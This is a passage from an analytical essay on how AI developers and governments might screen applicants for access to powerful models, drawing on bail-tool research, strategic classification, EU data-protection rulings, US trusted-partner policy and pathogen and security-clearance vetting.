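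A court would have struggled to pick out the good judges in advance. They overrode the tool about as often as the others, for similar-looking defendants, and had similar years of experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The good judges differed in how they used facts that the tool lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, and they jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

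An access team could make the same mistakes if its reviewers treat a foreign address as a warning sign, or become stricter with everyone after reading about a breach. It also shouldn't assume that its most senior reviewers, or those who make the fewest exceptions, are the best at deciding when to make one.

The 90 per cent figure depends on the researchers' estimate of how jailed defendants would have behaved. Without any assumptions about those defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anything from 0 to 98 per cent. Using the lenient judges narrows this range a great deal, and several versions of the method gave similar answers, but the result still depends on extrapolation.

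A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems at first to favour the judge. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine facts about a defendant, including age, and a further formula turns its scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. The judge saw the tool's output in about half of the cases, chosen at random. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data.

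| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision as the tool | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the recommendation moved the judge slightly towards it but did not measurably change how often the judge was wrong. Following the tool alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on more people than the judge did. For violent crime, it would also have led to more errors in total. Llama 3, an open-source language model given the same facts, was also less accurate than the judge.

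Much of this may come from where the tool's designers set the threshold. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, and the judge imposed it in about 25 per cent. A stricter threshold produces more false positives even if the tool ranks people just as well, as in the mammography example. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by holding the release rate fixed, but the Dane County comparison includes it. For missed court dates, the judge's decisions were clearly preferable if one unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed appearance that bail might have prevented. At lower ratios the data were inconclusive, and the researchers found no ratio at which the tool was clearly better.

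So a judge who overrules a badly placed threshold can improve decisions without being good at spotting exceptions. Similarly, if reviewers in an access programme overrule half of all refusals at 45 points, the simplest explanation may be that the pass mark of 50 is too high. Lowering it would also help applicants whose reviewers never make exceptions.

### Evidence from other fields

Angelova and colleagues describe studies from hiring and medicine that mostly agree with theirs. Hiring managers who often overruled a recommendation ended up with worse employees. Differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most of doctors' departures from a guideline on treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do, perhaps because they know more.

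*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. This is a demanding standard, because a person might improve with the AI's help and still do worse than the AI alone. According to MIT Sloan, the combination was more likely to succeed on tasks where people alone did better than the AI alone.

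This is awkward for an access programme, which probably doesn't know whether its reviewers are better than its points table. If the table is better, allowing overrides will tend to lose some of that advantage. If the reviewers are better, showing them the total may help. The AI systems in those experiments are several years old, and a better system would outperform people more often.

Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews more recent research on courts and concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. The change in Kentucky was larger, but a score has little effect, good or bad, when judges mostly ignore it.

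### Why people make bad exceptions

One reason reviewers overrule a score is what Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a formula make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the formula faster than in a person who made the same mistake. A reviewer who remembers one impostor being admitted because of a high score may distrust the scores for months. Her own mistakes are less likely to bother her, because a programme rarely finds out that someone it refused was honest.

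A table that treats everyone alike can still lead to unequal treatment once people may overrule it, and aversion doesn't explain why some people benefit from exceptions more than others. In the Virginia courts where the score seemed to have most influence, racial disparities grew, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. An early analysis of the Dane County trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found hints that the tool made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men it rated as risky. In an access programme, exceptions would probably favour applicants whose referees the reviewer knows.

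Fear of blame can also make people follow a score too readily. In a second study of bail, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The rate at which they did so returned to normal shortly after the vote, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. If a developer's reviewers suddenly agree with every refusal after an embarrassing incident, that doesn't mean they have become more accurate.

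People sometimes notice when a score is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect were given some miscalculated risk scores because of a software fault. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the faulty scores than the correct ones. This is good evidence for keeping a person who can stop an obvious mistake, such as the table giving Petrie no points for an identity document that is in her file. It is weaker evidence that the same person can improve on a correctly calculated total.

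### Ways to combine a reviewer with a score

The loosest arrangement is to show reviewers the score and let them decide freely. Virginia did nearly this, and judges gradually lost interest in the score. Kentucky found that a recommendation has more influence than a number. Albright also cites a study of American immigration detention in which release rates fell by half after the agency's software stopped recommending release, although its risk predictions changed at the same time. Staff who design an advisory score should therefore take as much care over the wording shown with it as over the score itself.

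A stricter programme could make the score the default and require reviewers to give a written reason for departing from it. In the city Angelova studied, pretrial officers needed a supervisor's approval before they could recommend overriding the tool. They still recommended an override in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. Requiring approval may keep overrides fairly uncommon, but it doesn't stop them from mostly favouring one outcome. As with the British visa tool, officials should have to write as much to refuse an applicant as to admit one.

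The programme should also say what counts as a reason. Following Meehl, it could accept only a specific fact that someone has checked and that the table doesn't already cover. "She seems genuine" would fail, but "I called the server's owner on the number listed on his company's website, and he confirmed the note" would pass. If reviewers keep giving the same reason, the programme can add it to the table so that every applicant benefits.

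Capping the number of overrides can also limit the damage. Suppose that reviewers may admit only 25 of the 508 refused applicants in the earlier example. Even if they chose at random, the chance of admitting any of the eight attackers would be only about one in three. With 100 overrides, it would rise to about 83 per cent. A cap also makes reviewers save exceptions for the strongest cases. But the twenty-sixth applicant who deserves an exception would be refused, so the programme would need a way to refer such cases to someone more senior. A cap makes little sense for facts that count strongly against an applicant, because reviewers who had used up their quota would have to admit a known criminal.

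Dietvorst and his colleagues later found that people predicting pupils' test scores were much more willing to use an imperfect formula if they could adjust its forecasts, even by only a few points. For this reason, an access programme could let reviewers add or subtract up to five points, which would be just enough to admit Petrie but too few to admit the former analyst with 30.

Courts can't easily give a bigger role only to the 10 per cent of judges who make good exceptions, but an access programme might be able to. It could send reviewers staged applications, some with a genuine fact that excuses a low score and others with a convincing forgery. Only reviewers who reliably told the two apart would get the power to overrule the score.

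### The Israeli army interview

The last arrangement lets the reviewer contribute before anyone calculates the total. Daniel Kahneman described an example in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In the 1950s, as an officer in the Israeli army, he had to fix an interview that was almost useless at predicting how well recruits would do. Interviewers had been chatting with each recruit and then forming an overall impression. Kahneman, who had read Meehl's book, chose six traits, such as responsibility and sociability, and wrote factual questions about each, such as how many jobs the recruit had held and how punctual he had been. Interviewers had to rate each trait before moving on, so that a good first impression wouldn't spread to all six. A formula then combined the ratings.

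The interviewers hated Kahneman's procedure, and one complained that he was turning them into robots. As a compromise, he told them to finish the six ratings, then close their eyes, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give an overall score from one to five. When the army later compared the results with commanding officers' evaluations, the sum of the six ratings predicted much better than the old interviews had, though still far from perfectly. To his surprise, the closed-eyes score did just as well as the sum. He put both into the final formula with equal weight.

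This is one man's account of work he did more than fifty years earlier, but it fits the research on interviews, in which impressions from free conversation did worse than the written record. The army interviewers formed an impression only after gathering facts and rating them one by one. That impression then counted for a fixed share of the result, so an interviewer's strong liking for a recruit could not outweigh everything else.

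Whether the reviewer's overall impression is worth including depends on how much it overlaps with the other items. In the hiring studies, on the stricter estimate, a formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.40 with job performance, and experts' predictions had one of 0.28. Suppose that a programme standardises a score and an impression of these strengths and gives them equal weight. Using the earlier formula for equal weights, the result has an accuracy of

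(0.40 + 0.28) / √(2 + 2*r*),

where *r* is the correlation between the score and the impression. If *r* is 0.3, accuracy rises to 0.42. If *r* is 0.6, it falls to 0.38, and the programme would do better to leave the impression out or give it less weight. A reviewer who has already seen the total will tend to agree with it, so she should write down her impression first.

In Petrie's case, the table could include an item, worth up to ten points, for how well an applicant explains a past sanction. A reviewer would call the server's owner, rate the explanation and submit the rating without knowing her total. If her note earned eight points, Petrie would have 53 and get in. But the item would have to be in the table before anyone opened her file, and the reviewer would have to do the same for every other applicant with a suspension.

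## Should the criteria be published if applicants can then game them?

If Petrie could see that the points table gives 20 points for signed authorisation for every system, she would ask her second client for a signature and qualify with 65 points. But an impostor would also learn from the table which document to forge.

In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, the screen refused 500 honest people and let in two attackers. Suppose that publishing the criteria helps 200 of those 500 supply what was missing and get in, but also lets in one more attacker. The programme already accepts about 62 wrongful refusals for each attacker it stops, so it presumably thinks letting in one attacker is at least as bad as 62 wrongful refusals. It might still think 200 is too many to accept to keep out one attacker, and so favour publishing. The real figures would depend on how easily applicants can acquire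 or fake whatever earns points.

### Cheap signals and costly ones

Moritz Hardt and three colleagues put this problem into mathematical form in *Strategic Classification* (2016). In their game, a "jury" announces a rule for accepting or rejecting people. A "contestant" with features *x* can then change them to *y*, at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). If *f*(*y*) is what the resulting decision is worth to him, he chooses the *y* that maximises

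*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*).

The jury wants to judge each applicant correctly as they were before they changed anything. If acceptance is worth more to applicants than the effort or money needed to change a feature, they will change it, and the jury will no longer learn much from that feature.

Suppose that access is worth $5,000 to every applicant and that a programme looks at two features. One is a professional membership that anyone can buy for $200. The other is a record of published research that would take $50,000 worth of work to build from nothing.

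| Feature | Honest applicants who have it | Malicious applicants who have it | How many times as common among the honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership, rule secret | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Membership, rule public | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Research record, rule secret | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| Research record, rule public | 60% | 5% | 12 |

Once the rule is public, everyone without a membership buys one, so membership no longer separates the two groups. The research record still predicts as well as before, because acquiring one costs $50,000 and nobody spends that much to get access worth $5,000.

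But a gang that expects to steal $1 million would spend the $50,000, and an honest freelancer still wouldn't. A feature that costs everybody the same keeps out the people with the least to gain, who may well be the honest ones. The best items are those that honest people already have from their work. Petrie, for example, has three credited vulnerabilities because finding them is her job.

The jury can also allow for gaming by raising the pass mark. If each extra point costs $500 and access is worth $5,000, applicants will buy up to ten points. A programme that wants to admit people whose real score is at least 50 can announce a pass mark of 60. Everyone who deserves to pass still can, but an honest applicant with a real score of 52 now has to buy eight points that add no new information. Those points cost $4,000, which someone in a poorer country might not have.

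Some changes that applicants make just to gain points are welcome. If Petrie had bought her hardware key only because the table rewarded it, her account would still be harder to steal. If she got her second client's signature for the same reason, it would still give her permission she ought to have before testing anything. A programme loses accuracy only when applicants raise their scores without becoming safer.

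Criteria are also hard to keep secret. Refused applicants talk to each other, reviewers change jobs, and anyone who is allowed to reapply can learn something from each refusal. An attacker with a large budget is more likely to gather this information than a busy hospital engineer. Secrecy may therefore leave honest applicants guessing while the most determined attackers work out most of the criteria.

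### A score built to survive publication

Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight tried to design around gaming in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). They worked in Kenya, where some lenders use data from people's phones to decide who gets a small loan. Volunteers installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The researchers paid them to change particular habits, which showed how hard each habit was to change. For example, volunteers could change how many texts they sent more easily than how many calls they received.

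They then built two kinds of rule for guessing facts about a person, such as income. Ordinary rules gave each habit the weight that best fitted the existing data. "Strategy-robust" rules also accounted for how easily people could change each habit. The researchers paid volunteers if a rule classified them in a particular way, and showed some of them how the rule worked. When people knew the rule and had a reason to game it, the robust rules predicted better than the ordinary ones.

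This is good evidence that publishing a score needn't ruin it. But the volunteers were ordinary people earning modest sums, and the researchers could measure how hard the score was to manipulate by paying them to manipulate it. An access programme can't hire real attackers to see how much effort they would put into a false reference. It could ask security testers to estimate how hard each item is to fake, and give fewer points to the easy ones, though this is closer to expert judgement than to the Kenyan method.

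### Checks that nobody can predict

Programmes also have to decide whom to investigate after approval. William Press, a computational scientist, showed in 2009 that when offenders are rare, concentrating on the riskiest customers can be no better than choosing at random.

Suppose a programme has 1,000 customers and one of them is an attacker. A hundred customers fit a risk profile, and each of them is nine times as likely to be the attacker as any other customer, so there is an even chance that the attacker fits the profile. Staff pick one customer at a time for a thorough check, which always exposes an attacker, and keep no record of whom they have checked. If a customer has a chance *q* of being picked each time, it takes 1/*q* checks on average to reach that customer.

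| How staff choose | Average checks needed | If the attacker knows the profile and avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 800 | 1,200 |
| Only people who fit the profile | Half the time, never finds the attacker | Never finds the attacker |

If staff check people in proportion to their risk, they need 200 checks on average to find an attacker who fits the profile and 1,800 to find one who doesn't. The overall average is 1,000, the same as for random checks, because staff keep rechecking the same innocent people. Press proved that the best compromise is to check people in proportion to the square root of their risk. Here, that makes people who fit the profile three times as likely to be checked as everyone else, rather than nine times.

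Staff who keep records can do much better, needing about 300 checks on average if they check everyone once, starting with the riskiest. But a clean result can go out of date, because an approved customer can turn malicious or have their account stolen the day after a check.

The right-hand column is my main reason for bringing Press into an argument about secrecy.

Random checks work just as well on an attacker who has read the programme's full policy, because he can't know when he will be checked. A programme that makes enough of them can safely publish more of its criteria.

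### When a written rule pays for itself

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compares settling a law's content in advance with leaving it to be settled later. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because lawmakers settle its content before anyone drives. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what speed was reasonable. A rule usually takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work each time someone has to follow or apply it, because drivers must guess what a court would think and the court must work it out.

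Rules therefore cost less overall when the same question comes up often. Suppose a points table costs $100,000 to research and write, and then $50 per application. A general standard such as "trustworthy applicants with a defensive purpose" costs $10,000 to write and $500 per application, counting both the reviewer's time and the applicant's. The table becomes cheaper after 200 applications. A tier for individual defenders could receive that many quickly, while a tier for people who test power grids might never do so.

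A secret points table provides only part of this benefit. Reviewers can apply it quickly, but Petrie has to guess what to send, just as she would under a standard. Kaplow's analysis assumes that lawmakers know enough to write a sensible rule. In a programme's first months they may not, so it can be reasonable to decide a few dozen cases individually, publish what they had in common, and turn that into a rule later.

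### A right to know why

European law gives some refused applicants a claim to an explanation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people generally have the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. The law makes exceptions, such as when a contract requires such a decision, but even then the person can usually contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

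The EU Court of Justice extended this protection in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An access programme therefore couldn't avoid the law just by having a reviewer sign off on every total, and it would matter whether the reviewer ever disagreed with one.

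In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court said the customer was entitled to understand which of her personal data the company had used and how. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not.

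Petrie would then learn that a second signature would have got her access. An impostor would find the same explanation just as useful. The court did allow for trade secrets, however. A company that claims one must show the disputed information to a regulator or judge, who weighs the two sides' interests.

Only living people have these rights, so a hospital or testing firm could not use them. Petrie could try to if she lived in Germany and applied in her own name, although a court would have to decide whether losing access to a model affects her as seriously as losing a loan. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve their more permissive cybersecurity tiers mainly or entirely for organisations, so the rulings help least with the most valuable kind of access. Employees named in a firm's application could ask what data the developer holds about them, but this would not entitle them to learn why the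 application failed.

Applicants also have weaker legal protection under holistic review than under scoring, because the rule on automated decisions doesn't apply when a person really decides. A developer could avoid some duties by replacing an explainable scoring table with a reviewer who can't explain her decisions. Petrie could still ask to see her personal data, which can include a reviewer's comments. In a 2017 case about an Irish accountancy exam, the same court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data.

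American credit law treats organisations better. A lender that turns down a business must give specific reasons, although a larger business may have to ask for them. Telling an applicant that it "failed to achieve a qualifying score" doesn't count as a reason. Lenders have operated under this rule for decades without publishing their formulas.

### The secret American criteria

None of these rules settles the dispute over the US government's "trusted partners", the organisations that may use the most capable models early. Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, their access is meant to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure", according to Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). The order doesn't define who qualifies. Officials finished a framework for carrying it out by the start of August,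 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared on 10 September.

The order classifies the tests of a model's hacking ability and the threshold at which a model comes under the framework. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the order but gives the security argument for classifying them, which is that adversaries who knew the tests could work out which exploits the government can and can't detect.

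That is a good reason to hide a test of models, but it has little to do with choosing customers. The order also doesn't classify the framework as a whole. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who said that being unclassified didn't mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". The White House did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons (*White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026).

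The government may have better reasons than it has given. A list of partners would show foreign intelligence services whom to hack, which is an argument for hiding the names but not the criteria. Officials may also not have known enough to write a good rule in June, when they were approving customers for GPT-5.6 one at a time. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, thezvi attacked that policy as opaque but hoped that predictable procedures would follow. On Kaplow's reasoning, not knowing enough becomes a weaker excuse with each customer the government approves.

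The risk of gaming is also a poor reason to keep these criteria secret. Criteria based on what an organisation does are among the hardest to fake. A company can't pretend to run a regional power grid for long, and it won't acquire one just to qualify for access to a model.

### Does secrecy favour incumbents?

Critics make this charge about two groups of companies. The first is the AI developers whose models the government reviews. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials previewed the framework for a selected group and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Officials did not let the companies that attended scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A large developer that attended can still plan a release around what its staff remember.

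The effect on competition is less certain than the effect on information. The framework reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that this exclusion could help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. It could also hurt them if customers come to prefer "government-approved" closed models.

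The other group is the trusted partners. A bank that can search its software for flaws months before its rivals has an advantage, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggests that the title of trusted partner alone may be worth money. Mingyan Liu argues for open criteria in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organisation. Without them, she argues, places may go to well-connected firms rather than to smaller infrastructure companies that need the model more.

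Her precedent is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA set up in 2021 without publishing clear membership criteria. Its first members included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Verizon, and CISA's own advisers later told it to be more open about how to join. This shows that unclear criteria cause complaints, but clear ones might have produced the same list, because the biggest vendors also protect the most customers.

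Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that secrecy leaves room for people to suspect cronyism, a claim that needs less proof. Even officials who chose every partner on merit could not show that they had. This worry crosses party lines. Rocco, in *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House*, counts 28 organisations behind a September letter asking for the framework's release.

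### What published criteria might say

Liu wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to write the criteria after public consultation. The memo's full text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, suggests that a partner should have:

- a record of contributing to a critical infrastructure sector, and a specific use for early access;
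- enough security to protect its access to the model;
- a public benefit that matches the commercial advantage it would gain;
- responsibility for overseeing and logging its use.

A business relationship with the developer would not disqualify anyone, but could not be the reason for choosing them. The government would reassess partners from time to time.

The security and logging requirements would still work if published, because a company that meets them in order to qualify becomes a safer partner. A "specific use" is easier to game, since any competent consultant can write one. The third item is a standard in Kaplow's sense. Two honest officials could easily disagree about whether a hospital chain's public benefit "matches" its commercial gain, and the memo gives no scale for measuring either. A rural water company could use the list to prepare its application but not to predict whether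 it would be approved.

Liu estimates that detailed criteria would have a one-off cost of $2.5 million and then cost less than $1 million a year. The one-off cost would be $25,000 per partner if there were 100 partners, but $500 if there were 5,000. The case for detailed criteria is therefore stronger if the government plans to give many more organisations access.

De Mooy (*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026) points out that the government has long published export-control thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while classifying its methods of assessment. She concedes that developers can arrange their work to stay under a published limit, so she would use the limit as a first screen and back it up with tests. She also wants developers to get written reasons for a decision against them, with narrow redactions for national security, and an appeal to a different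 authority. A water company turned down as a partner would need the same reasons and right of appeal.

### Publishing the factors but not the weights

A common compromise is to publish the criteria but not their weights. The company behind FICO scores, which American lenders use widely, goes slightly further. It publishes five categories and their approximate importance, such as 35 per cent for payment history, but does not publish the formula. OpenAI's help page for Daybreak only names its four factors.

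Hiding the weights probably gives less protection than it seems to. In the studies that Dawes described, equal and even random weights predicted almost as well as carefully chosen ones, because people who do well on most items do well under nearly any weights. For the same reason, an attacker who can fake every item doesn't need to know the weights. Secret weights mainly hinder an attacker who can fake only one or two items and wants to pick those that count most.

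Unpublished criteria also hinder Petrie, who doesn't know that one signature matters more than a dozen further vulnerability credits. A programme could more safely publish point values to help her if it set them so that easily obtained items can't add up to a pass. In her table, the identity document, account history and hardware key total 40 points, ten below the pass mark, so publishing those three values would do little to help someone game the criteria.

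It is better to hide the details of verification. Applicants need to know that a client must authorise their tests, but not how staff confirm that the client exists or which references staff will check at random. An outside auditor could see both the weights and the checks, much as a European judge can examine a trade secret without publishing it.

A developer could also measure how much publishing the weights helps applicants game the criteria. It could run staged applications with 100 testers who should be rejected, giving 50 the full table and the other 50 only the list of factors. If 20 of the first group got in and 10 of the second, publishing the weights would have doubled the number of false acceptances, and the developer would have good reason to keep them secret. If both groups did about equally well, it would have little reason to keep the table from Petrie.

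## How do gates to pathogens, state secrets and bank accounts decide?

A published federal statute lists the facts that bar a scientist from working with anthrax in the United States. The list is hard to game, since knowing the rules doesn't remove a felony conviction. Those who control access to state secrets, bank accounts and synthetic DNA use looser criteria, and each group leaves a different part of the decision to judgement.

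| Gate | What is fixed | What is left to judgement | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pathogens | Nine disqualifying categories | Suitability to handle the most dangerous agents | A federal programme, plus the laboratory for those agents |
| State secrets | Thirteen guidelines | How much each fact matters, and the decision itself | Government adjudicators |
| Bank accounts | A duty to identify customers and assess their risk | Which facts count, and whom to turn away | The bank |
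| Synthetic DNA | Lists of dangerous sequences | Whether a flagged customer has a good reason for the order | The supplier |

### Nine ways to fail a pathogen check

The US government calls the most dangerous pathogens and toxins "select agents". They include ricin and the organisms that cause anthrax and smallpox. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* bars nine kinds of "restricted person" from having them:

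- people with a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison;
- people under indictment for such a crime;
- fugitives;
- unlawful drug users;
- people in the country unlawfully;
- people with a past commitment to a mental institution or a ruling of mental incompetence;
- citizens of countries that the government lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents, and anyone acting for those countries;
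- people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces;
- members and agents of terrorist organisations.

Any one of these disqualifies an applicant, and nothing in the applicant's favour can outweigh it. A conviction for tax evasion bars even a celebrated virologist, just as a conviction for armed robbery would.

Scientists can't apply on their own. In the process that *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes, an official at the scientist's institution requests access through a government system and generates an identifying number for her. She fills in a form, and the official sends it to the FBI with two fingerprint cards. The FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group then searches federal databases for anything that would put her in a barred category. In 2004, after clearing a backlog of several thousand applications, the FBI was routinely finishing these checks within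 45 days.

The Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals in 2024, including renewals, and barred 18 people, or about 0.4 per cent. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one fell into the mental-health category. Four appealed and all lost. The rule leaves so little to interpret that an appeal will rarely succeed unless the FBI has its facts wrong.

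The programme barred nobody that year for links to terrorism. Even if one of the 18 people it refused had been planning an attack, refusing the other 17 would not have prevented any attack.

The figure of 0.4 per cent also understates how many people the rule keeps out. NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), a report by the government's advisory board on biosecurity, suggests that institutions screen out unsuitable candidates before applying and that the prospect of a check deters others. An Iranian doctoral student who has read the list, for example, is unlikely to apply.

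At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. The programme reports that since it began in 2003, work in its laboratories has caused no known illness or death among the public. This is reassuring about safety but is only weak evidence that the screen works. Even if none of the 8,902 people had misused their access, that would show only, by the 3/*n* rule given earlier, that fewer than about one in 3,000 people do so, and the rate might have been just as low without the bar.

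### Bruce Ivins

Bruce Ivins began working at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, in 1980. The FBI concluded that he alone posted the anthrax spores that killed five people and made 17 others ill in the autumn of 2001. He killed himself in 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) notes that the scientists who reviewed the FBI's laboratory work made no finding about anyone's guilt.

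A federal judge authorised nine experts, most of them psychiatrists, to study Ivins's mental-health records. They found that he had a long history of mental illness before the laboratory hired him. Ryan's *2001 Anthrax Attacks Were Preventable* (2011) reports that they concluded this history would have disqualified him from a secret-level clearance if officials had known about it. He couldn't have worked with anthrax without that clearance.

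Ivins had left the history off his medical forms. But he named a psychiatrist on his disclosure forms, according to *Panel*, a CBS News report on the findings. He had revealed a dangerous side of himself to her about a year before he got the job. Background investigators never interviewed her or looked at her records.

The statute became law on 26 October 2001, after the letters had gone out, so it came too late to prevent the attacks. It did not lead to his removal afterwards either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Army Issues New Regulations on “Biological Surety”* (2008) cites a newspaper report that he kept his clearance and his laboratory access until 10 July 2008, although the FBI already suspected him. He presumably passed the FBI's records check during those years, since the rules required one.

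The nine categories missed Ivins because they depend on official records. He had admitted to break-ins, but only to mental-health professionals, which did not give him a conviction, and seeing a psychiatrist did not count as being committed to an institution. Reynolds (2011), in *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review*, quotes the panel's view that only an involuntary commitment stopped him from carrying out a mass shooting. He was committed in July 2008, the same month he lost his access. The bar on people who have been committed would therefore have applied to him only once everybody around him knew he was dangerous.

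The investigators who vetted him were free to consider anything and had his psychiatrist's name, but they didn't call her. Applying a formula to the same file wouldn't have fixed this, because the failure was in collecting information, not combining it. A fixed instruction to interview every clinician an applicant names would probably have helped more than a points total or a wiser adjudicator.

The panel reviewed the case in hindsight, and its chairman had consulted for the FBI during the investigation. It studied one suspected killer and none of the other scientists with psychiatric histories who never hurt anyone. Its members didn't believe that a "bioterrorist profile" exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). Army regulations from July 2008, however, listed arrogance, inflexibility and suspiciousness among the traits that could disqualify someone. If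 supervisors considered 5 per cent of the people now approved for access to select agents arrogant, a rule like this could disqualify about 445 of them.

The advisory board had looked into psychological tests, credit checks and similar assessments in 2009, and found very little evidence that they can identify dangerous insiders. It advised against requiring them nationally, partly because talented young researchers might choose a field with less paperwork. Although the board had no briefing on how the Army vetted Ivins, its conclusion is compatible with the panel's. Reading Ivins's medical records might have excluded him, but that doesn't show that testing thousands of scientists would identify other dangerous insiders.

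### Judging the whole person

The government has since required each laboratory that holds the most dangerous agents, which it calls Tier 1, to decide for itself whether a person is suitable, in addition to the FBI check. Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance*, the laboratory should consider the "whole person", including anything in their favour. It may check past jobs and degrees, call referees and hold an interview. If it finds an offence, it should ask how serious it was, how long ago it happened, whether there were others, and what the person was going through at the time. It should also count it in the person's favour if they volunteered the facts and against them if they tried to hide them.

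Petrie would do better under this guidance than under her points table. The table deducts ten points for her one suspension, even though it was five years ago and she reported it herself.

The guidance contains no scale for weighing any of this, and the Federal Select Agent Program leaves each institution to design its own procedure. At the end of 2024, 119 institutions had Tier 1 agents, so one might reject a scientist whom another would accept. The laboratories must also keep assessing people after approving them. Staff have to report worrying behaviour in themselves and their colleagues, and the programme encourages laboratories to let people give up access temporarily, for example during a long illness, which makes it easier for them to admit to being unwell.

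Security clearances are based on the same idea. The Security Executive Agent's *SEAD 4*, a government directive in force since June 2017, sets common criteria for everyone who needs access to classified information. The law firm Compass Rose Legal Group lists its thirteen guidelines, which include foreign influence, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions and misuse of computers.

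The U.S. Army's *Adjudicative Guidelines* require the adjudicator to reach "an overall common-sense determination". Each guideline describes facts that raise a concern and facts that ease it. A checklist that covered only debt would treat two applicants who each owed $30,000 alike, even if one owed it for hospital treatment that she was paying off in instalments and the other for gambling that he had concealed.

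An applicant for a security clearance first fills in a long questionnaire about her life. Investigators check records and interview people who know her, and an adjudicator then decides. An adjudicator who intends to refuse normally has to give written reasons, and the applicant can reply and appeal. An employee of a government contractor can also ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. The applicant can correct mistakes on appeal, but the government is more likely to win because adjudicators must resolve doubts in favour of national security. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1988, outside tribunals have generally declined to reconsider whether someone deserved a clearance.

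This is structured professional judgement without a rating scale. The research on grant reviewers found that sharing a list of factors doesn't make people agree. Adjudicators have also had to work from incomplete files. In 2009 GAO examined about 3,500 investigation reports that adjudicators had used to decide on top-secret clearances at the Defense Department. It estimated that 87 per cent lacked required documents, most often proof of the applicant's employment. The audit is old, and a different agency now runs the investigations, but it found the same weakness as the Ivins case. If a file is missing a former employer's account, adjudicators may differ on whether to assume that all was well.

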